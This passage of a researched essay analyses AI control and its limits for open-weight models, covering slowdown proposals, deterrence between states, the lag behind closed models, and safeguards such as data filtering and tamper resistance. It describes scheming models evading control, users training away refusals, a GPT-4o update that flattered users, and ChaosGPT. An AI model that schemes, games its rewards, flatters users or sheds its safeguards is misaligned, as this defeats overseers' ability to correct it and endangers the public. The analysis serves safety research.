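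Amodei hopes competition, which can make companies more reckless, can also make them safer. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, some safeguards could help a company recruit enough to make up for the burden of adopting them. But this works best for a company in the lead, and Amodei admits being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to become safer.

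OpenAI has suggested a different limit. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies compare their models by how well they predict text, measured by log-perplexity. A lower score means better predictions. The scores of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent ones. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Pachocki wants developers to promise not to pass certain limits, based on this and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their AIs.

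This would amount to an agreement to stop together near the control ceiling. Pachocki thinks major advances in training could come as early as 2027, and he doesn't expect AI-assisted work on alignment and monitoring to keep up, so he has reason to want the agreement soon. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he didn't propose a first limit or a date.

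The measure also covers only the first stage of training, and scores from different companies are hard to compare. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by other means, such as training models to reason before they answer. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress.

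Other critics ask who should decide the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning. By contrast, Freedom Bunker reports that entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam thinks the regulator would be the plan's weak point and that the largest companies would write the rules in their own favour. The outside evaluators could ease Karpf's worry by checking whether companies keep a promise to slow down, but Zvi says the companies have not given them all the promised access.

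### What governments have done so far

A binding limit requires governments to act, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, have not agreed to one. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

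The governments have taken smaller steps. In September the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, and Amodei notes that under it the industry would take steps similar to embedded evaluation. The United States and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two countries had also agreed to hold talks. A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a conflict, and talks could lead to further steps, but neither gives developers more time yet.

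Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that progress would be too fast, and the AIs' work too complex, for people to understand what was happening, so he favours a verified deal between the two countries. Some companies may be willing to slow down, since eWeek reports that both Amodei and Hassabis would accept a somewhat slower pace if Chinese companies agreed to it.

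### Deterrence between states

Even if governments won't agree to slow down, fear of sabotage might make them do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state racing for AI dominance threatens every other state, because everyone is in danger if it loses control of its AI, and it may be able to dominate its rivals completely if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage its project before either happens, and each state holds back because it expects the others to do this.

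Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They believe this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the race. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

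Unlike the plans that rely on restraint, deterrence doesn't require a state to trust its rivals, and nobody has to prove that a particular AI is scheming before acting. If it worked, it could also give developers years instead of months to use their AIs for safety research. They would still need control, though, because they would be running dangerous AIs below the level at which rivals would attack.

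The threat works only if a state can tell when a rival is getting too close. Data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily see how fast the AIs inside are improving. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so its government might attack a project that posed little danger, or wait until sabotage could no longer stop a dangerous one.

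Deterrence between states also does little about a race between companies in the same country. If China threatened to sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, American companies would still not know which of them should slow down. Each might go as close as it could to the level of capability that a foreign government would consider threatening, which may not match the highest level that safeguards can handle. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, so states would still have reasons to keep up with one another.

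The greatest danger is that sabotage leads to war. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a state may be tempted to strike before a rival becomes too strong to stop. War could then push a government's developers into Shlegeris's existential war regime, where they would accept a large risk of AI takeover to avoid defeat. Greater openness about data centres would reduce this danger by making mistaken attacks less likely. It would also help inspectors verify a treaty, so governments could start by being more open before deciding whether to rely on threats or an agreement.

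## Why does control not carry over to open-weight models?

Deterrence, treaties and promises to slow down all depend on there being only a few developers, each running its own models. Open-weight models don't meet this condition, because once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no say in how carefully other people run the model.

In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Dickson (2025) points out that nearly all control research assumes that whoever runs an AI wants to stay in control of it and will take at least some precautions. The operator must also be able to enforce those precautions, which is much easier for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Dickson expects leading companies and governments to take some precautions even in an arms race, because they have the money and the motive, but many of the people and firms that build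 on open models may take none.

A control researcher replied in the comments that this assumption is inherent in the subject. Control techniques are ways for a developer to reduce the risk from its own AIs, so they are useful only to developers who want to reduce it. The researcher did not claim that all developers would want to.

In 2024, Dickson asked several researchers why they worried much less about open models than about the leading companies' closed models. The most common answer was that the danger would appear first in closed models, which would give the world time to react before open ones caught up. But every developer would then have to hold back from releasing a powerful open model, because, Dickson argues, a single one creates roughly the same risk of losing control as if every model of its class were open.

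### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A developer that keeps its weights private usually lets customers use the model only through its own servers. It can therefore watch for misuse, check who its customers are and cut off those who break its rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can generally do this centrally for a published model. Dickson adds in a follow-up essay of February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, that people can download such models anonymously, so those who intend harm have access from the start. Nearly all the defences Amodei proposed in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* assume that people who intend harm don't have this access.

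The developer also loses the ability to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people have been downloading more than three million times a month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a developer can offer a safer replacement. But people who already have the old model can keep it and pass it on.

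For control, the worst loss is probably the ability to shut down every copy. Redwood's 90 per cent chance of catching a schemer before any attack succeeds depends on the company being able to stop using it after the first failed attempt. Suppose instead that ten strangers each run a copy of a scheming open model, and that each copy makes one attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success. Somebody may catch the first copy, but the other nine keep running. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

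$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A published model can also become more dangerous after its release. One of Dickson's readers gave the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta published in July 2024. By February 2025 people could cheaply train it to reason at length before answering, which had not been possible when it came out. Anyone who tested the model in July therefore tested a weaker system than people could build from it seven months later.

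Users can remove or weaken safeguards that developers publish along with the weights. Monitors and filters are separate programs, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave them off. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can weaken this safeguard by training the model further. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025), the MIT researcher who led the 2026 survey, reported about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards.

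### What control can do for different operators

People leave safeguards off for different reasons. In comments to the US government, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which has long warned about losing control of AI, named both incautious and malicious actors among the dangers of powerful models. Only the incautious ones might accept help with safeguards. Other operators of open models will be as careful as the best AI companies.

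A careful company that runs an open model on its own servers can use nearly all of Redwood's measures and shut down its own copies. It can also run a control evaluation without the developer's help, because a red team with the weights can train the model to attack the safeguards.

The company will usually know less about the model than the original developer does. Casper and colleagues note that several groups may modify an open model before a company uses it, and that any of them could add harmful behaviour. This makes control harder but doesn't defeat it, because control measures are already designed for a model that may be hostile. The larger problem is that the company's safeguards cover only its own copies. If it found that the model was scheming, it could warn other users but couldn't make them stop using it.

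*A careless operator* means no harm but has never thought about scheming or doesn't want to bother guarding against it. Control can help such operators if someone else has done most of the work. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that safeguards published with a model can protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that firms can build them into products. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all published companion models for this purpose. But software that screens text for harmful content may not notice an AI that is secretly working against its user.

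Careless operators will probably keep a safeguard that is on by default and adds almost no expense or inconvenience. They are less likely to keep one that slows the AI down or interrupts it to ask for approval. Even a hurried AI company may have a few safety staff who object when somebody removes a safeguard, whereas a person running a model at home can remove it without anyone objecting.

*An operator who wants to cause harm* will remove any controls that get in the way. Some people will try to cause harm even without a serious plan. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but the models of the time were weak. Dickson expects somebody will eventually try every possible use of AI agents, however destructive.

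Control cannot directly stop an operator who wants to use a model for an attack. It might even help them, because an attacker whose AI was scheming could use control to keep it from sabotaging the work. Protection has to come from people and AIs that the attacker doesn't control.

### How many bad actions the world can withstand

In a comment on Redwood's 2024 essay, a reader argued that open-weight models become catastrophically dangerous at a much lower capability than closed ones because there are so few ways to control them. A supporter of control basically agreed that transformatively powerful open-weight models would make the situation much more dangerous and that control would be unlikely to suffice.

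The supporter also gave rough odds that humans would lose control or that more than a billion people would die. If such a model were open and scheming, and alignment methods were no better than they were then, the chance would be about 80 per cent. If anyone could easily use a perfect solution to misalignment, it would be more like 20 per cent. Most of the danger in these guesses comes from misaligned AI, but the 20 per cent remains even when every AI does what its operator wants.

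If the chance of scheming is 30 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the chance of disaster from a scheming model is 80 per cent, the overall risk would be 24 per cent. At the company with safeguards, it was 3 per cent. These figures are guesses, but they show how much the lower risk depended on an operator who used the safeguards.

The supporter still thought control had something to contribute. Nobody can realistically stop open models from carrying out a small to moderate number of arbitrarily bad actions, whether the idea comes from the user or from a scheming AI. If the world can withstand that many, it may be possible to prevent many more. If $N$ is the number of serious attempts and $p$ is the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe, the overall risk is

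$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

as long as the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds ($p$) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

To keep the overall risk below 1 per cent across a thousand attempts, each attempt's chance of success would have to be about one in 100,000. So the outcome depends on the balance between attack and defence. If a lone attacker can do enormous damage and defenders can do little about it, even a few attempts pose too great a risk.

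Control could help keep $N$ low if careful organisations owned most of the world's computing power and used safeguards on it. Others could still run open models, but not on a very large scale. The supporter thought this might stop rogue AIs or people from rapidly building much stronger AI, and might prevent the worst cyberattacks, which could require a great many AIs working at once. Careful organisations could also share easy-to-use safeguards and pool evidence about whether an open model was scheming.

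Scarce computing power does much less to prevent an attack that needs only a little advice from a model. The reader who began the exchange feared that a biological attack would need too little computing for anyone to monitor the hardware. The supporter agreed that probably nothing could stop a competent attacker from using and further training models of realistic size on a small scale, and saw some hope only for far larger models. This is the weakest point in the case for control, because the attacks that are hardest to prevent may also be among the deadliest.

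The control researcher who answered Dickson argued that people are better off if some developers, preferably the most powerful ones, have aligned or controlled AIs, even when others run misaligned AIs with no safeguards. The safer AIs could help defend against attacks and compete with the misaligned ones for resources and in research.

This works best for defences that people can test, such as security patches. It is harder to arrange when an attack is already under way, because the defending AIs might need to act quickly and with broad powers. A developer that doesn't trust its AIs controls them by withholding those powers. If it relaxed the safeguards to let them fight rogue AIs, it would have to hope that its own AIs were not scheming.

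Daniel Kokotajlo is more confident that the strongest AIs would deal with the problem. Dickson quotes him as saying that if somebody published a dangerous model in about 2028, an "army of superintelligences" would probably discover any terrorists who used it to build a biological weapon. Dickson replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of open-model users and the power to intervene in other countries. No government could set that up quickly or impose it alone, and many people who fear AI takeover also fear governments with such powers. Kokotajlo's answer also assumes that people still control the superintelligences, which AI control alone could not ensure.

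In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander expects smaller attacks to give a warning before larger ones, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks governments would react strongly to the first deaths or the first very expensive hacks. He admits that biological attacks are so rare that there might not be one in the short time between those two stages. He also doesn't expect a warning from a superintelligence planning a takeover, since it would hide until it was ready.

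Even if a government quickly banned new releases, people would continue making attempts with the copies they had already downloaded. Alexander's argument is therefore more reassuring if the first open model to cause real harm is still far from being able to cause a catastrophe. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want societies to prepare better and developers to build stronger safeguards, which in the formula means reducing both $p$ and $N$.

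### The case for publishing the weights

Open models also have large benefits, some of them for safety. In July 2026 a group of technology companies argued in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that open models strengthen competition, expand opportunity and help mitigate risk. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories and quotes the letter's warning that closed models can be breached, misused, or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI had signed, although they offer mostly closed models, but Anthropic had not.

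Outsiders have a harder time checking closed models, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. With an open model, any competent researcher can examine the weights, repeat others' tests or try a new safeguard without asking permission. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1, a powerful Chinese model, allowed independent safety research on a system close to the best of its time. Control research can benefit too, since researchers outside the large companies need capable models to test their safeguards on.

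Fortune (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, compared open models to open-source software, which became a foundation of the internet despite early doubts. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run these models, so Huang has a commercial interest in the argument. Mark Zuckerberg has similarly argued that open AI should be safer because many people can scrutinise it. The comparison with open-source software works better for finding faults than for fixing them. When programmers find a hole in open-source software, they can usually patch it. Researchers who find that a model is scheming may have no reliable way to make it stop, and attackers would not install a fix if there were one.

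The other main benefit is that open models spread power. If AI does most of the world's work, a few companies that own the best models could decide who may use them and for what. Alexander thinks an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. Dickson, who wrote both essays to warn about open models, calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and regards open models as one of the few checks on the power of the leading companies. Safeguards against a hostile AI do not protect the public from the company that owns it, which could keep its AIs perfectly under control and still use them to gain far too much power.

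Developers do not have to publish every model. Casper and colleagues think that opening the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate power or hold back science. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, likewise rejects a simple choice between open and closed. A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of users. This gives the developer some time to monitor how they use the model and reconsider the release, but only until it publishes the weights.

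### Safeguards inside the model

Some researchers hope to keep the benefits of openness by building safeguards into the weights, where users can't just switch them off. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A model gets most of its knowledge from the first and largest stage of its training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

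In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this by training several fairly small models from scratch. They removed material related to biological threats from the training data, then tried to teach it back to the models. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at preventing this as defences added after training, and it didn't make the models noticeably worse at other things. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, a step being one round of adjustments to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

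OpenAI's researchers, however, found that one form of filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Filtering also doesn't remove a model's ability to understand what it reads, so a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example by connecting it to a search engine. An attacker would have to find the right material, which might be a serious obstacle for an amateur but a small one for an expert.

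Filtering also seems to work better for whole fields of science than for habits such as refusing harmful requests. Scheming depends on an AI's goals, so leaving biology out of its training would not make it less likely to scheme. Hacking is one of the skills that most threatens control, but it overlaps so much with protecting computers that it is unclear whether filtering could remove an AI's ability to hack without making it worse at defense. The best results so far are for misuse in biology, and they are of little help in keeping a scheming AI from causing harm.

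Progress has been slower on *tamper resistance*, training a model so that later training can't easily undo its safeguards. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test the methods, the best withstand only around several hundred steps of hostile training. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even resistance to thousands of steps, so it is not yet clear that anyone can build in a meaningful barrier.

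A method of this kind can be useful without being perfect. If it stops nine out of ten amateurs, it reduces the number of serious attempts even though experts get through. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, cutting the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63 to 9.5 per cent. But the experts who remain may be more dangerous than the amateurs who give up, so the risk would fall by less.

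Few developers report using these methods. Casper and colleagues looked at the documents for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six of the developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI reported that, before releasing its model gpt-oss, it had tested what someone could do by training the model further for harmful purposes. The others may have done more than they reported, but a company deciding whether to build on one of these models would usually have no published evidence of how well the model's safeguards survive tampering.

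## How far behind are open-weight models, and what could be done in that time?

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its developer publishes it, so the best time to prepare for a dangerous one is before then. The open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in the best open-weight one, limits how long that preparation can take. Most estimates of the lag from 2026 are between three and seven months.

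### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. An earlier Epoch study found a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

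The four-month lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat the 149.7 of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from mid-November 2025, but not the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five days later, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was already five months behind when it was published.

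The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag only for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks of varying difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. When the models had to attack simulated company networks from start to finish without help, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

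The simulated attacks are closer to real ones, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the networks had no defenders. GLM-5.2 had also caught up only with models from before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had observed. On an index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

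Later figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on hacking in October, and that open models were about 7 months behind in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated a general lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but few of the other measurements suggest that the gap is closing.

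The newest figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that he scores all models on one fixed index, so that changes to the tests don't distort the comparison. He counts the days between an open model's release and that of an earlier closed model that scored at least as well. Most leading open models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 on release, but the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December, when it was still the best open model. A lag measured on release day will usually be shorter than an average like Epoch's, which includes the wait between open releases.

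### What a benchmark lag can miss

Several reasons suggest that the real lag is longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. If public benchmarks showed only half the gap, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of eight.

An open model can also match an older closed model and still be far behind the newest one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that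 a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which succeeded GLM-5.2 as the leading open model, also found a wide gap on hacking.

Few people can run the best open models themselves. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. People can rent the larger models from hosting companies, but those companies could monitor what they do.

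Defenders may have less time to prepare for misuse than the benchmark lag suggests. An attacker needs only a model good enough for a particular attack, and no one may notice when closed models first reach that level. If companies take two months to recognise a new danger, a four-month lag leaves two months to respond. Open models are also cheap, so an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude model. AISI did little to optimise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

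### Models the public has not seen

All these figures compare open models with closed models that companies have released or at least announced, but the companies also have stronger ones. The Indian Express reports that METR's study of Anthropic covered three unreleased models. The first finished training in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. The first had therefore existed for at least three months when METR published its findings on 5 November. If an open model matched it four months after a public release, Anthropic would have had that level of capability for at least seven months.

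A company can use those extra months to prepare, but outsiders can't start preparing until the company tells them what its model can do. Keeping a model private may therefore give its developer a longer lead without giving a hospital or a government any more warning.

The public figures don't clearly show a growing gap, though some people think AI is widening it by speeding up research inside the leading companies. If closed models had improved twice as fast since the end of October 2025, as METR found for Anthropic, while open models had kept their old pace from three months behind, the lag would now, in early December 2026, be eight months, but Raschka measured three. In that scenario, open models would have made thirteen months of progress at the old pace, putting them ten months beyond the October 2025 frontier, a point closed models would have passed after five months.

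Either open developers have sped up too, or much of the closed developers' progress is in models they haven't released. The second explanation fits METR's data, in which the acceleration is clearest when unreleased models are included. But METR studied only one company, and Raschka used a different index, so the gap between the strongest internal models and the open ones could be growing without outsiders being able to measure it.

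### Months instead of years

Redwood's plan assumed one to three years between the leading developers' first transformatively useful AI and a large risk from other developers. This was close to the evidence at the time. Dickson's *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* quotes an Epoch estimate from that period that open-weight models were about a year behind, with a range of 5 to 22 months. The 2026 estimates are all below a year.

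Subtracting Redwood's three months of set-up from a four-month lag leaves one month for research. If AI made the research 30 times as fast, that month would produce 2.5 years' worth of the 30 years of research Redwood had in mind. The table applies the same calculation to the other estimates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months | Research completed before open models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
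| Epoch AI, May | general capability | 4 | 2.5 years |
| Mozilla, September | length of tasks | 4.4 | 3.5 years |
| AISI, July | hacking | 4 to 7 | 2.5 to 10 years |
| Epoch AI, October | hacking | 6 to 7 | 7.5 to 10 years |
| Raschka, December | general capability at release | 2 to 6 | none to 7.5 years |
| Redwood's premise, 2024 | risk from other developers | 12 to 36 | 22.5 to 82.5 years |

To complete all thirty years of research, developers would need a lag of 15 months, nearly four times Epoch's estimate. If they finished the set-up in advance, they could do ten years of research in four months. Even that assumes a speed-up far beyond what today's AI seems to provide.

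The comparison is rough because the lag and the premise are about different things. Someone who downloads a model as good as a leading company's AI may be able to do much less damage with it, which would give the world more time than the lag suggests. But a careless company with a closed model could become dangerous before any open model does. Still, the lag is short enough that relying on Redwood's one to three years requires a specific reason to think open models of that capability will arrive late or do little harm.

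### Whether an early warning would help

Dickson gives four reasons to doubt that the world would react in time, even if the danger first appeared in a leading company's closed models.

The company might not tell anyone. Dickson noted in 2025 that even Anthropic, whose disclosure promises were probably the strongest, had committed only to publish summaries about models it had deployed, not those still in development. More recent evidence is mixed. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic had invited METR in. In September, it also revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable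 to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Companies do disclose some dangers, but they largely decide which ones and when.

Even with full disclosure, people might disagree about whether the evidence was alarming enough. Researchers had already differed widely in their reactions to experiments in which models schemed or interfered with their own rewards, and senior policymakers had hardly reacted. Dickson quotes Shlegeris, who became more pessimistic during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Experts could not agree about what the bill said, so he doubted they would quickly agree about something as confusing as a model's motives.

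Other developers might also keep publishing open models. Dickson's main example was Meta, which was then firmly committed to them. Meta has since made its main models proprietary, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. This weakens the objection for Meta, but not for the Chinese companies that now publish nearly all the strongest open models. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, wants to make the most advanced capabilities as widely available as possible.

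Finally, no government has promised to stop dangerous open releases. SB 1047 would have put only modest requirements on open models, yet the AI researcher Andrew Ng and an alliance of companies including IBM and Meta fiercely opposed it. Dickson concluded that a much stricter worldwide rule would be very hard to pass quickly.

Events in the spring of 2026 partly tested the early-warning argument. Jumps in hacking ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 led to international warnings, so the argument's first steps went roughly as its supporters hoped. But open releases continued, with Z.ai publishing GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot announcing Kimi K3 in July and publishing its weights soon afterwards. Their developers could reasonably say that these models were still weaker than the two that had caused the alarm. Still, if a clear warning about hacking did not lead to a pause, a disputed warning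 about scheming seems even less likely to.

### Enforcing a stop

A government that wanted to stop open releases would face practical problems too. Rules in one country would do little against a risk that crosses borders, and companies could use open models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Dickson thinks effective rules would need at least the United States, the European Union, China and Russia to cooperate. He considered a lag of under a year unrealistically short for negotiating such an agreement, and the latest estimates put the lag at either less than or slightly more than half a year.

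Weights might also leak. In 2023, Meta shared an early Llama model with selected researchers, and within a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. Better security would make leaks less likely, but stronger models are more tempting to steal. Governments might need severe penalties and intrusive surveillance to keep people from using copies already in circulation. Decades of rules against piracy have not stopped people from getting pirated films and software. Dickson doesn't recommend such surveillance and doubts that the public would accept it.

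These problems are much worse for recalling a model than for preventing the next one, because anyone can copy a published model but only a few companies can train one close to the frontier. Governments know who those companies are, and an agreement between the US and China could cover most of them without monitoring millions of home computers. It would not help with models published before it was made.

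### Whether self-improvement needs a frontier company

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that people should worry first about the companies at the frontier. On this view, the biggest danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. Today's open models are neither intelligent enough nor able to work long enough to do this. Even if they were, AI research needs an enormous amount of computing power that smaller developers don't have. danielms therefore wants to stop frontier development and does not think this requires a ban on open models. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, which is a reason for caution but does not affect the argument about computing power.

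The argument is convincing for takeovers that start with rapid self-improvement. A person with one copy of Kimi K3 can't run the thousands of experiments that a leading company can, and would struggle to run the model at all without renting many chips. Scott Alexander similarly thinks, writing in Astral Codex Ten, that open models would pose only a limited threat of takeover if the companies had aligned their stronger closed models, which he says have stayed about six months ahead for several years. But he adds that nobody knows how to align AI yet, so the companies don't have the problem under control either.

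The argument is less reassuring about Moonshot, Alibaba and other companies that both publish weights and own or rent large data centres. It might also stop holding if researchers found ways to improve AI with much less computing power. Pausing the frontier companies could also bring open models closer to the frontier. If the lag is four months and closed developers stop for six weeks while open developers carry on, the lag falls to about two and a half months. It would fall less if open developers learn a great deal from closed models, for instance through *distillation* (training one model on another's answers).

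*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises AI 2027, a well-known scenario co-written by Kokotajlo, for leaving out open models. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the public gets access to superintelligent AI in 2028, but the scenario never mentions what people are doing with open models at that time. The critique argues that open models could be much riskier in a slowdown, because some catastrophes require less capability than a takeover does.

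The computing argument doesn't cover attacks that need only a little help from a model, or attacks that run on other people's computers. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark of Anthropic describes a prototype computer virus built by researchers in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. It uses open-weight models to break into machines, then runs on the chips it finds there. This is a laboratory demonstration, and hijacked computers are a poor substitute for a data centre for training a superintelligence, but they might be enough for an attack that only has to spread.

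### What the United States and China are doing

American policy on open models has so far been mostly about China. In July 2026, some officials wanted to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models, according to Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Soon after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models, @IT reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", which Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats as an argument about trade. A ban might protect American developers' income, but criminals would ignore it, and the weights would stay online.

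Many technology companies objected, and the government seems to have left open models largely alone. Its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for hacking risk covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The reviews therefore leave out the models that can't be withdrawn after release.

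In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, contrasts America's attempt to keep its lead through control with China's attempt to spread its AI around the world. Krikorian notes that the leading open developers are mostly beyond the US government's reach. China supports several of them, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. However, some are becoming less open for their own reasons. Moonshot tightened its licence for Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest recent model. Across the industry, developers are waiting longer after announcing a model to publish its weights, increasingly for commercial rather than safety reasons. The lag could therefore grow without government action, but developers could end commercial delays if they stopped being profitable.

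Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American company's claim that a Chinese model is too dangerous to publish. Controlled AIs could help by producing demonstrations that Chinese experts could repeat for themselves.

### Testing before release

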